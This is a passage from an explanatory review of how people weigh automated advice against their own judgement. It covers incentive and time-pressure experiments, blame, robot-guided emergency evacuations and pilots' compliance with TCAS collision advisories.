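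The agreement rate would change less, because someone who works out every problem often reaches the advised answer anyway. With two possible answers and independent errors, this happens on about 68 per cent of problems. The rate would therefore rise from 68 to 100 per cent, even though the person's opinion of the advisor has not improved.

### What a second costs

A second is worth whatever a person could gain by using it for something else. Suppose someone has five minutes, enough to work out ten problems. If only ten arrive, the time has no other use, and the person should work them all out. If 20 arrive, the best plan is to work out ten and take the advisor's answer on the rest. Timers led puzzle players in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment to make a similar trade, working much faster for slightly lower scores.

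People may overestimate how much time advice saves them, as *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found for AI on simple tasks. If the person in the example thinks the work will take 60 seconds instead of 30, they will start following the advice when each second loses them only a sixth of a point.

The size of the reward matters as well. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a general rule for someone who knows both accuracies. That person should accept the advice if:

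advisor's accuracy ≥ own accuracy − cost of effort / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

At 0.5 points a second, 30 seconds of effort uses up 15 points. If a right answer earns 100 points, a person who would be right 85 per cent of the time alone should follow an advisor whose accuracy is above 0.85 − 15/100 = 0.70, such as one that is right 75 per cent of the time. If a wrong answer also loses 100 points, the threshold rises to 0.85 − 15/200 = 0.775, and the person should do the work. Higher stakes therefore give people a reason to think for themselves only if they are more accurate than the advisor.

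People can also check advice for a few seconds instead of accepting it outright or starting from scratch. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models how long they should check. In a simple model of this kind, a check lasting *s* seconds catches an error with probability 1 − e^(−*αs*), so each extra second catches less than the one before. Suppose the advisor is wrong 25 per cent of the time, a missed error costs 100 points, and *α* is 0.1, which means that a ten-second check catches 63 per cent of errors. Minimising the combined cost of missed errors and time gives these results:

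| Cost of a second | Best checking time | Answers with a missed error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 16 seconds | 5% |
| 1 point | 9 seconds | 10% |
| 2 points | 2 seconds | 20% |
| 2.5 points or more | None | 25% |

As long as some checking is worthwhile, the share of missed errors equals the cost of a second divided by 100*α*, regardless of the advisor's accuracy. People check a more accurate advisor for less time, so just as many errors get through. *Counting the Bandages* makes the same prediction for people who judge the error rate correctly, and predicts faster but worse work from people who trust the system too much. These predictions have not been tested, and the first depends on how quickly longer checks stop finding errors.

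### Paying for accuracy

If people respond to payoffs, paying them for accuracy should make them follow a good advisor more and a bad one less. *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of a good advisor on almost 1,500 people, who estimated the prices of Airbnb flats in Vienna. Some received fixed pay, some earned more for accurate estimates, and others competed in a tournament.

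The algorithm was far better at the task than the participants, and both performance pay and the tournament made them rely on it more. After the first flat, performance pay raised the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance people moved from their own estimate toward the algorithm's, by about 0.09.

People on performance pay also spent about five seconds longer on each flat, nearly all of it on their initial estimate, before they saw the advice. The extra effort did not make those initial estimates reliably better, and the pay did not significantly reduce the error in their final estimates. People can therefore work longer and also follow advice more, which would be surprising if there were a simple trade-off between effort and advice.

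Some participants learned that the algorithm also drew on human experts. This description increased reliance, especially among people on fixed pay.

Older experiments by Arkes and Ashton found that financial incentives could make people rely less on decision aids. Greiner and colleagues suggest that those incentives encouraged unproductive effort instead of reliance on the aid. A bonus for accuracy can thus backfire if people think trying harder will make them better than the aid.

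Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied the opposite case, an advisor that was nearly always wrong. They asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. In three of their five experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for saying "I don't know".

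People were more careful with the advice when they had money at stake. In one experiment, they asked for it on an average of 4.5 out of six questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake. In another, where the advice appeared automatically, having money at stake raised the share of right answers from 7 to 14 per cent.

Even so, the people with AI and money at stake in that last experiment lost an average of 6.5 cents per question. They answered 14 per cent of questions correctly, declined 7 per cent and got 79 per cent wrong. People without AI lost less than one cent per question, largely because they declined 39 per cent of the questions. Those with AI may have been responding to the payoffs as they understood them, since they could reasonably have expected much better advice.

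Paying people for right answers and giving them feedback can help them reject wrong advice. In an experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid one group 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them after each question whether they had been right. This group rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in a group without the payments or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, 92 per cent compared with 88. Because the same group received both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

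A bonus alone may achieve little. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters working without AI were right 67.3 per cent of the time without a bonus and 68.9 per cent with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Among raters with AI assistance, the bonus did not reduce overreliance or significantly raise accuracy. A possible explanation comes from research on online workers, reviewed by Holstein and colleagues, which found that performance pay improves quality only on tasks where more effort produces better work.

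### Bonuses, penalties and a time limit

In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith tested several kinds of pressure on the same task. Participants recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written to deceive, in an answer-first design. The AI was 86 per cent accurate on a larger set of reviews, but they chose the reviews shown to participants so that it was wrong on half of them. They did not tell participants how accurate it was.

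The first version of the paper reports two experiments without a time limit. In the first, 40 people received fixed pay, while 45 could lose part of a bonus. Each mistake cost the bonus group 80 cents of a possible $2 on half of the reviews, and 10 cents of a possible $1 on the other half. After seeing the advice, people on fixed pay changed 11.6 per cent of their answers, while those who could lose a bonus changed 16.3 per cent of theirs.

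When mistakes cost 80 cents, people were more likely than those on fixed pay to replace a wrong answer with the AI's right one, and about as likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. When mistakes cost 10 cents, people gave up right answers more often than those on fixed pay. Haduong and Smith suggest that people were less cautious with the smaller penalty because they could make several mistakes and still earn a bonus.

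The researchers conclude that performance pressure improves the use of AI advice, but their evidence is weak. The effects were very small, and overall accuracy was 48 per cent with fixed pay and 49 per cent with the bonus at risk. They also rejected about three quarters of submissions, for reasons such as failed attention checks, so the remaining participants may have been unusually careful.

In the second experiment, 76 people also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI's verdict. The larger penalty no longer significantly affected how often people adopted correct advice. With the smaller penalty, people again gave up correct answers more often than those on fixed pay. Haduong and Smith suspect that the highlighting made the AI too persuasive.

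The revised version reports an experiment that added time pressure. Each of the 302 participants judged reviews under three kinds of pressure: a bonus for right answers, a penalty for wrong ones, and a bonus with a time limit. One group saw no explanation of the AI's verdict, another saw highlighted words, and a third read a short explanation written by ChatGPT.

The three kinds of pressure did not significantly change how people used the advice when they saw no explanation or only highlighted words. Among people who read ChatGPT's explanations, adding a time limit to the bonus made them less likely to adopt correct advice and more likely to accept wrong advice. The penalty also affected how often this group resisted wrong advice. It probably made them resist less often, since people in the experiment as a whole resisted less under more pressure.

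A greater desire to save time cannot by itself explain the effect of the time limit, because it would have led people to adopt more of the AI's right advice as well as more of its wrong advice. The limit may instead have left them too little time to judge whether the AI's explanation made sense.

### Paying people to decide for themselves

Holstein and colleagues tried to offset the cost of effort by paying a bonus to people who solved a problem themselves and got it right. In their model, the bonus must equal the cost of effort divided by the person's accuracy to cancel that cost exactly. In the example at the start of this section, where each second takes away 0.5 points, the cost of effort is 15 points and the accuracy is 0.85, so the bonus would have to be 15/0.85, or about 18 points.

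In one experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. Each person saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose to accept the answer or classify the image themselves. One group earned six pence for every right answer. A second earned three pence for every right answer, plus three more if they had classified the image themselves. A third also earned three pence, plus six more if they had classified the image themselves when the AI had low confidence.

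| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer outright | Accuracy | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reward either way | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Bonus for solving any image | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus only when the AI had low confidence | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer outright but barely changed their accuracy. Many people who could earn a bonus on every image chose to "solve" an image and then entered the answer the AI had just shown them. The copying rate was 45 per cent in this group and 17 per cent in the group without a bonus. Copying was a sensible way to earn the bonus quickly, but it makes the 13 per cent figure a poor measure of how much people depended on the AI.

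The bonus limited to low-confidence images worked better. On images that people generally classified better than the AI, accuracy rose from 50 to 57 per cent. However, this group reported more mental effort and completed fewer images. All three groups had five minutes, so the experiment shows how pay affects people who are short of time but not how they respond when the value of each second changes.

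### When people overrule a better advisor

The payoff comparison explains less well why people overrule good advice. In Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment, participants often overruled a system they knew to be right on 92 per cent of pairs, although accepting every answer would have been quicker and more accurate.

Feedback and pay reduced this behaviour in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but participants still rejected 8 per cent of the chatbot's correct answers. In their countdown experiment, compliance with correct advice fell, which also counts against the payoff account unless timeouts explain the drop. Under that account, people should comply more when time is scarcer.

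The payoff account could still hold if it is based on what people believe about their own accuracy. Someone who feels 95 per cent sure of an answer has reason to overrule a system that is right 92 per cent of the time. The belief may be wrong, as in the face-matching experiment, where even people who felt certain made many mistakes. But if researchers can choose whatever beliefs fit the behaviour, the account can explain almost any decision. To test the account, researchers need to measure people's confidence before the advice appears, then check whether people overrule the advisor only when they think they are more likely than the advisor to be right.

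People may also want something other than accuracy and speed. They may enjoy solving a problem, be curious about the alternative, or worry about what others will say if they get it wrong.

### Who takes the blame

Blame can change the best choice even when there is no penalty for taking longer. In the earlier example, the person is right 85 per cent of the time and the advisor 75 per cent. Suppose the person's own mistakes bring criticism equivalent to losing 100 points, while mistakes made by following the advice bring none. Working the problem out is then worth 85 − 0.15 × 100 = 70 points, less than the 75 from following. If only mistakes made by following the advice brought criticism, following would be worth 75 − 0.25 × 100 = 50 points, and the penalty for taking longer would have to be much larger for the person to comply.

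Some organisations have rules that partly settle whether people will be blamed for following or rejecting automated advice, such as those that require pilots to obey certain collision warnings. Without such rules, people have to guess how much blame they will face.

In *Following wrong suggestions* (Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri, 2019), people imagined following a suggestion that turned out badly. They felt less responsible when the suggestion came from an intelligent machine than when it came from a human expert. Because they only imagined the situation, they may have guessed wrongly how they would feel in a real one.

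*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found a slight tendency in the opposite direction. Observers judged people who had followed advice to act selfishly or unselfishly, and gave a higher score the more responsibility they placed on the advisor. When people had followed advice to act selfishly, the average score was 37.8 for a human advisor and 35.7 for an AI. Observers therefore held people who had followed an AI slightly more responsible, though they did not punish them more. Officers may be wrong to expect the blame to fall on the machine.

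In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of bail decisions, people blamed AI and human agents to a similar degree. Blaming the AI need not excuse the person who followed its advice, because observers can hold both responsible.

Accountability, the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone who will evaluate it, can make people more careful. Marcoccia and colleagues cite work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which people accountable for accuracy less often followed an automated recommendation that other evidence contradicted. An officer accountable for the length of the queue would have a different incentive.

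Accountability can also make people favor advice that looks easy to defend. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) compared decisions about what a business does, such as whether to sell an asset, with decisions about what it tells outsiders, such as how much the asset is worth. Reporting decisions usually bring more scrutiny than operating decisions.

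The theory was about managers, but the participants were members of the public who imagined owning a house. Some estimated its value to decide whether to sell, and others to report it on a business loan application. They then saw an estimate from either an algorithm or an estate agent and could revise their own.

When participants did not know how accurate the advisor was, they relied on the algorithm more for the loan application than for the sale. Aghazadeh and colleagues think this was because an algorithm seems objective. In a further experiment, people preferred the algorithm over the agent more strongly when they were given the goal of being objective instead of accurate.

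When participants were deciding whether to sell, telling them that the advisor had a high but imperfect accuracy rate increased their reliance on both the agent and the algorithm. For the loan application, it still increased reliance on the agent but had a smaller effect on reliance on the algorithm. People may pay more attention to the algorithm's known errors when they expect to have to justify relying on it.

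The two decisions differed in more than accountability. A loan applicant may want the house to look valuable, while an owner deciding whether to sell needs a realistic price. A more direct test would give everyone the same decision and tell only some of them that they would have to explain it. Adding a deadline would show whether people rely more on an algorithm when they have no time to prepare their own reasons.

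## Emergencies: following because no alternative is visible

People can't weigh advice against their own judgement if they have no basis for forming one. A visitor who hears a fire alarm in an unfamiliar building may not know which way to go. If a robot then offers to lead the way, the visitor may follow it because they see no alternative. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as trust.

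### A robot in the smoke

Much of the disagreement concerns an experiment at Georgia Tech, which Paul Robinette and four co-workers reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). The researchers told participants to expect to follow a robot to a conference room, read an article there and answer questions about it. Participants also knew that the study was testing how well the robot could guide people to a room, but they did not know there would be an emergency.

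According to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the researchers, 26 people took part for $10 each. The robot led 13 of them to the room efficiently and the other 13 by a roundabout route. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* describes the robot leading people in circles or into the wrong room.

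Once a participant was inside, the researchers closed the door and filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which now had its "Emergency Guide Robot" sign lit and its arms pointing toward an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the participant had come in by was nearby and, according to a Georgia Tech Research Institute press release, marked with exit signs.

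All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 it had led astray a few minutes earlier. This figure leaves out two participants who never left the room and another two whom the researchers excluded, according to Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016). If the two who stayed count as not following, 26 of 28 people, or 93 per cent, followed the robot.

Thirteen people are also too few to show that the earlier mistakes made no difference. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had misled them, all 13 people in a group would still follow it about one time in 18.

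The researchers then tried worse failures on 16 more people. For some, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and a researcher announced that it had broken down. For six others, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room with no visible exit, and most of them still did not leave the way they had come in. Robinette reported in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions and three used the marked exit. That total includes 11 of the 16 added participants and all 26 of the original ones. The researchers found that only mistakes during the emergency deterred people from following the robot.

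Some participants said they had followed the robot because of its sign. But Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues report in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* that only a third noticed the doorway they had entered through. The others could hardly have chosen an exit they had not seen. The behavior of those who did notice it is harder to explain, because most or all of them followed the robot despite having an alternative.

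The Georgia Tech Research Institute suggests that the robot became an "authority figure" that people were more likely to trust under the time pressure of an emergency. The researchers also considered that participants may have known they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Wagner reports that participants gave the emergency low scores for realism, though it left them more confused. Everyone faced the smoke and the alarm, so the experiment cannot show how many would have followed the robot without urgency.

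Later experiments with real alarms produced similar results. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), a robot led each person to a cubicle and stayed in the room. Four minutes later, the experimenters triggered the smoke alarms, and the robot gestured toward the door and led the way to a distant exit that the person did not know. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), 112 people, alone or in groups, heard an unexpected smoke alarm while a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95 per cent followed it.

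Robots do not always attract so many followers. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes another group's simulated evacuation, in which only about 12 per cent of people followed a real robot.

### Faulty robots on a screen

People abandoned faulty robots much more readily in virtual experiments. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked people recruited online to find their way out of a virtual maze laid out like an office building. Participants chose whether to use a guide robot, went through the maze, and then chose again for a second maze. The robot either went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds, wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight.

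In one experiment, 106 people could earn a $1 bonus for each maze. The bonus began to shrink after 30 seconds and disappeared after 90. In the other, 129 people had 60 seconds to escape while the screen showed an emergency warning and a countdown. The researchers asked them to act as they would in a real emergency and told them they would "survive" only if they got out in time.

In the first maze, 85 per cent of people chose the robot when they could earn a bonus, and 70 per cent chose it in the emergency version, where they had to survive. Many in the emergency version said they did not want to put their life in the hands of a machine. The table shows what happened in the second maze among people who had used the robot in the first.

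| Goal | Robot's performance in the first maze | Used the robot again | Reported trusting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | Went straight to the exit | 83% | 80% |
| Bonus | Wandered or stopped | 70% | 40% |
| Survival | Went straight to the exit | 97% | 90% |
| Survival | Wandered or stopped | 50% | 35% |

When people were playing for a bonus, a robot's failure greatly reduced their trust in it but had a much smaller effect on whether they used it again. Of the 42 people who went back to a faulty robot there, 20 did not report trusting it, and 12 of those 20 gave curiosity as their reason. When survival was at stake, people's choices followed their trust more closely. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2015), an earlier report on the same data, found that 26 per cent of people used the robot in the second maze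 without reporting trust in it when they could earn a bonus, compared with 12 per cent in the emergency version.

In an on-screen simulation of an emergency, half the people abandoned a robot that had failed them, but all 13 people in a smoky corridor followed a robot that had failed them. Chance is very unlikely to explain this difference. If each person were equally likely to follow or abandon the robot, all 13 would follow it in only about one experiment in 8,000.

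The experiments presented the choice differently. Maze participants chose whether to use a robot before the clock started, on a screen that showed both options, and the researchers had told them that about half of people survived without one. In the corridor, people had to notice the alternative on their own while an alarm was sounding. The Georgia Tech Research Institute instead suggests that the results differed because the corridor emergency was more realistic than the simulations. The experiments differed in both respects, so they cannot show which mattered more.

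People also seem to have been influenced more by what a robot did as they were deciding than by its record. In further virtual evacuations, the robot apologised for a mistake or promised to do better. According to Wagner's figures, trust was about 23 per cent when it did so immediately after the mistake and about 70 per cent when it waited until people had to choose an exit. In the corridor, people likewise saw the robot's lit sign and pointing arms as they decided, whereas its wrong turns had come earlier.

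### Asking people why they complied

After the corridor experiment, the researchers asked participants whether their decision to follow the robot showed that they trusted it. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) argue in *More Than Trust* that this question may have led participants to cite trust and hidden any other reasons. They instead asked people why they would or would not comply, without mentioning trust.

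The study used three scenarios, each with a robot the person had never met. In the fire scenario, an alarm sounds and the robot says, "This is not a drill," and asks the person to follow it to the assembly point. In the ID scenario, it asks the person to place a driver's licence or other identification on its back. In the cable scenario, it says that a nearby cleaning robot has malfunctioned and asks the person to unplug that robot's internet cable immediately.

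In the first of three pilot studies, the researchers recruited 46 people at a university, showed them videos of the robots and interviewed them in person. Some videos showed the TIAGo, which has a partly human shape, and others showed the Turtlebot, a small box on wheels. In another pilot, 50 people recruited online said whether they would comply, and then whether they would if a specialist, such as a fire marshal or security guard, had deployed the robot.

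| Study and robot | Would follow in the fire | Would hand over ID | Would unplug the cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, Turtlebot | 79% | 38% | 88% |
| Video, TIAGo | 93% | 25% | 66% |
| Online, sender unknown | 94% | 26% | 32% |
| Online, sent by a specialist | 96% | 38% | 44% |

Most people said they would follow the robot in a fire, however the researchers presented it, and most said they would refuse to hand over their ID. Answers to the cable request varied much more. At least two thirds of those who watched a video said they would unplug the cable, compared with a third of those online. The video group could see the robots, and some found the Turtlebot cute or thought the situation was not very serious. They also came from one university, were mostly men and answered an interviewer face to face. Any of these differences might explain the gap, so neither figure is a reliable estimate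 of how many people would unplug a real cable.

In the remaining pilot study, another 50 people rated online which assurances would persuade them. The robot could cite statistics, guarantee the result, mention a colleague who had complied, give background information, point to a notice or just repeat its instruction. In the fire scenario, repetition received the top rating most often, from 12 people, while in the ID scenario 15 people gave the top rating to background information. One participant said that statistics don't seem important when people need to evacuate. However, the differences between scenarios were not statistically significant, and in the fire scenario a guarantee of safety had a higher average rating than repetition.

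When people explained their answers, several reasons other than trust came up:

- **No other option.** One person had no idea where else to go in the fire, "so my only option is to follow". Another imagined being alone, in an unfamiliar place and in a moment of panic.
- **Authority.** The TIAGo's broad shoulders gave it the look of a policeman or a guide. Knowing that a person in authority had sent the robot reassured many participants, though it reminded others that someone could have programmed the robot to lie.
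- **An invented purpose.** One participant assumed that the robot asking for ID was there to check that visitors were supposed to be in the building. Nothing in the robot's request mentioned this.
- **Familiar robots.** People compared the robot with robot vacuum cleaners or robots in films. One was ready to listen because the robot recalled the intelligent little robots in *Star Wars*.

The "Emergency Guide Robot" sign at Georgia Tech probably worked much like an invented purpose. People could read what the robot was for and assume that someone responsible had put the sign there. The sign was no evidence that the robot could find an exit, and half of the original 26 participants had just followed the robot to the conference room by a roundabout route.

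### Whether following without a choice is trust

Weerawardhana and colleagues argue from Lee and See's account of trust that compliance can indicate trust only if people feel at risk and feel they have a choice. In the fire scenario, people face a serious risk but may see no choice. In the cable scenario, they have a choice but seem to feel little risk. Only the ID scenario clearly combines the two, since people risk their privacy and can easily refuse, as most did. Weerawardhana and colleagues therefore consider it the best test of trust.

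They apply the same argument to the Georgia Tech experiment. Participants could have used the marked exit, but in imminent danger they may not have felt they had a choice. The low realism scores count against this version of the argument, because people who doubted the fire would not have felt much danger. The argument works better if it rests on what people noticed, because someone who has not seen the other doorway has no choice of exits, whether or not the fire feels real.

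A defender of the trust interpretation can reply that people who follow a robot in a fire expect it to know the way. They could stay where they are or try a corridor at random, and they probably would not follow just any moving object, such as a runaway trolley. Weerawardhana and colleagues themselves say the robot seems to know more about the building than the person does. When people believe that the robot will use this knowledge to lead them out of a highly uncertain and dangerous situation, their belief comes close to Lee and See's definition of trust.

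Following a robot in an emergency shows only that it seemed better than any alternative the person could see. Suppose one visitor thinks the robot has a 40 per cent chance of leading the way to safety and a random corridor has a 30 per cent chance. This visitor follows the robot while expecting it to fail. A second visitor gives the robot a 95 per cent chance and follows it too. If both then see a marked exit that they think is 80 per cent likely to be clear, the first leaves the robot and the second stays with it.

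Asking people whether they trusted the robot does not fully solve this problem. In the emergency version of the maze, six people said they trusted the robot, even though it had led them to a dead end, because it did better than a human alone. They may have meant the same thing as the visitor who gives the robot 40 per cent.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the robot the same and varying how visible the marked exit is. Before people chose, researchers would ask them how likely the robot was to lead them to safety. If most people left the robot as soon as someone pointed out the marked exit, lack of an alternative would explain most of their compliance. If they stayed with it, and those with the highest expectations stayed most often, trust would be the better explanation. Researchers could also test a robot with no sign and no apparent connection to the emergency.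 If people followed it just as readily, trust in its ability to lead them to safety would be an unlikely explanation.

A virtual experiment that Wagner describes comes closest to the first of these tests. A robot guided people to a meeting room, either with or without mistakes. During the emergency, it offered to lead them to an exit on the right, and some participants also saw a crowd running to the left.

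| Robot's earlier guidance | Followed it when there was no crowd | Followed it when a crowd ran the other way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 75% | 45% |
| Mistakes | 60% | Less than 12% |

The robot's earlier mistakes lowered compliance by 15 percentage points when there was no crowd and by more than 33 when there was one. Most people kept following a robot they had reason to doubt when they saw no better option, and nearly all stopped following it when they saw one. This supports the argument that people follow because they see no alternative, although the crowd also gave them a reason to think the robot was wrong. An exit sign would be a fairer test because it would offer an alternative without the influence of other people's choices.

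The robot itself may keep people from noticing alternatives. Washburn and colleagues had students follow a delivery robot around a university library. At one stop, only half the participants noticed an emergency exit just outside their field of view, and when the robot was more engaging, nobody reported noticing it. The groups were very small, but the result fits Wagner's report that participants in the corridor experiment focused on the robot and few noticed the exit sign.

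Participants in the same library study did not follow every apparent prompt from the robot. When it stopped at a door marked as an emergency exit and waited for up to a minute, no one opened the door. There was no alarm, and participants could wait for the robot to turn around. They were also unsure what they were meant to do, because the robot communicated only by sounds, so their inaction may have been confusion more than distrust.

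The reasons people gave Weerawardhana and colleagues are weaker evidence than the crowd experiment, because nobody in the pilot studies had to act. Between 79 and 96 per cent predicted that they would follow the robot in a fire, close to the 95 per cent who followed one after a real alarm, but people can predict their behaviour correctly and still be wrong about its causes. Weerawardhana and colleagues suspect that some participants invented a purpose for the robot to justify a decision they had already made. "I had no other option" could be a justification of the same kind. Wagner notes that recordings of people's movements in evacuation experiments often conflict with what they say they did. Some people set off toward the robot's exit before turning to follow the crowd, and asking only about their final choice would not reveal that they had changed their minds.

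Many people ignore fire alarms, and after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center some were still at their desks six hours later. Wagner therefore recommends that evacuation robots act with authority, using emergency lights and forceful gestures. Weerawardhana and colleagues suggest that increasing the pressure until people feel they have no choice may help when immediate compliance is critical for safety. These methods could get people moving, but they would presumably work just as well for a robot heading toward a blocked exit. Wagner's first principle is that an evacuation robot must do no harm, and that developers should not deploy one until they have shown it meets this standard.

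## Collision warnings in cockpits and alerts in hospitals

The people who followed a robot through smoke had no training for the situation, and many saw no other way out. Pilots and doctors are trained to respond to warnings and usually have information of their own. Pilots have seconds to act on a collision warning, while doctors see alerts throughout the day as they prescribe drugs.

### How a collision warning works

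Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system, or TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If another aircraft may come too close, TCAS gives a traffic advisory, which helps the pilots look for that aircraft and prepare. If the danger grows, TCAS gives a resolution advisory, in which a voice says, for example, "Climb, climb" and the instruments show how fast to climb. When both aircraft have TCAS, the systems coordinate so that they do not send both aircraft the same way.

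Pilots have five seconds to respond to the first resolution advisory and 2.5 seconds to respond to any later one, according to *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a study by EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation. International rules require pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A stall warning takes priority, for example, but seeing the other aircraft does not justify ignoring the advisory, and pilots must never manoeuvre against it. Unlike a traffic advisory, a resolution advisory allows pilots to depart from a controller's clearance, according to the *ACAS II Bulletin* (2016).

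The American rule is looser. Pilots do not have to follow an advisory if they have definitely seen the other aircraft, according to the US business aviation association (NBAA, 2012).

One reason for a strict rule is that each crew's safety depends on what the other crew does. Suppose two aircraft are about to meet at the same height, and each has time to move 300 feet up or down. They pass 600 feet apart if both crews follow their advisories, but 300 feet apart if one crew stays level. If one crew follows its advisory and the other does the opposite, both aircraft move the same way and may collide.

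On 1 July 2002, near Überlingen in southern Germany, an air traffic controller told the crew of a Tupolev passenger jet to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, issued instructions for that crew to climb and for the crew of a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft to descend. The Tupolev crew continued to descend, the Boeing crew followed TCAS, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

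The rules and manuals of the time did not make clear which instruction took priority. The Tupolev crew had two conflicting instructions and had already begun to act on the first, so their choice is weak evidence that they distrusted TCAS. A later version of TCAS can reverse its advisories when one aircraft moves contrary to the advisory it was given, but only if at least four seconds remain before the aircraft's closest approach.

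### How often pilots comply

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar data from busy European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. It examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, but left 144 out of the assessment because the data did not show the required vertical speed.

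Two methods measured pilots' compliance. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with a fixed standard. Method B allows five seconds for the pilot to react and then a normal rate of acceleration. Method B counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction since the advisory.

| Response after eight seconds | Method A | Method B |
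|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | – | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS advises the pilot to level off. If the pilot reacts after five seconds and slows the climb at the normal rate, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute three seconds after the pilot reacts. Method B counts this as following the advisory, but Method A does not. Most of the "opposite" responses under Method A were probably late responses like this one.

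Under Method B, 90 per cent of pilots either followed the advisory or responded in the right direction but too weakly or too strongly. Compliance was therefore 38, 55 or 90 per cent, depending on how promptly and precisely a pilot must respond to count as complying. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add Method B to the safety data it provides to airlines in 2025.

Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found a similar gap. In their experiment, pilots complied with an advisory for an average of 96.6 per cent of the time it lasted, but for its full duration in only 68 per cent of runs.

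Pilots followed advisories least often when they had to begin a new manoeuvre. Under Method B, they followed 30 per cent of climb advisories and 34 per cent of descend advisories, compared with over 60 per cent of level-off advisories. Slow reactions do not explain the difference, because compliance with climb and descend advisories was no better after 12 seconds. Of 22 aircraft flying level when TCAS advised a climb, 15 showed no response after eight seconds.

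Level-off advisories typically appear when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly toward an altitude where the pilot already plans to level off. Some pilots who comply would therefore have done the same without TCAS, just as an agreement rate includes decisions people would have made anyway.

Failing to comply can be dangerous. In the close encounters that Michalski and Drozdowski analysed, aircraft passed an average of 407 feet apart vertically when pilots followed an advisory to descend (four cases), 295 feet when they responded too weakly (12 cases) and 60 feet when they did the opposite (two cases). These samples are small, and FlightGlobal reports that EUROCONTROL itself cautioned that the study is "not well placed" to determine directly whether poor compliance made flights less safe.

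### Why pilots deviate

Radar cannot show why pilots follow or reject an advisory, so EUROCONTROL also surveyed 3,800 pilots from 90 countries. Of the 1,321 who said how many advisories they had received in the past five years, 194 reported at least one that the crew could not follow or did not follow precisely. EUROCONTROL estimates that crews did not follow about 11 per cent of the advisories these pilots received.

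The survey collected 131 reasons:

| Reason | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| Saw the other aircraft or avoided it by eye | 59 |
| Advisory ended before the pilot could respond | 20 |
| Too close to the ground | 14 |
| Did not trust TCAS | 6 |
| Parallel approaches or closely spaced runways | 6 |
| Conflicting instruction from a controller | 5 |
| Other reasons | 21 |

EUROCONTROL considers about 38 per cent of the cases might have been legitimate, such as those close to the ground or in which the advisory ended too soon.

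Avoiding another aircraft by eye is risky because a pilot has little chance of telling whether the aircraft in view is the one that triggered the advisory, or where it is heading. In one incident that EUROCONTROL describes, a crew kept descending toward an aircraft they could see, which then turned and descended toward them. In another, a crew ignored an advisory to descend because the other aircraft was climbing below them and they thought descending would increase the danger.

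These crews had formed their own judgement and preferred it to the advice, as people often did in the answer-first experiments. An earlier warning seems to have made little difference to whether pilots followed the advice. They had received a traffic advisory first in 80 per cent of the cases where they followed the resolution advisory and 76 per cent of those where they did not. A traffic advisory gives pilots time to prepare, but also time to spot the other aircraft and decide to avoid it by eye, and these effects may cancel out.

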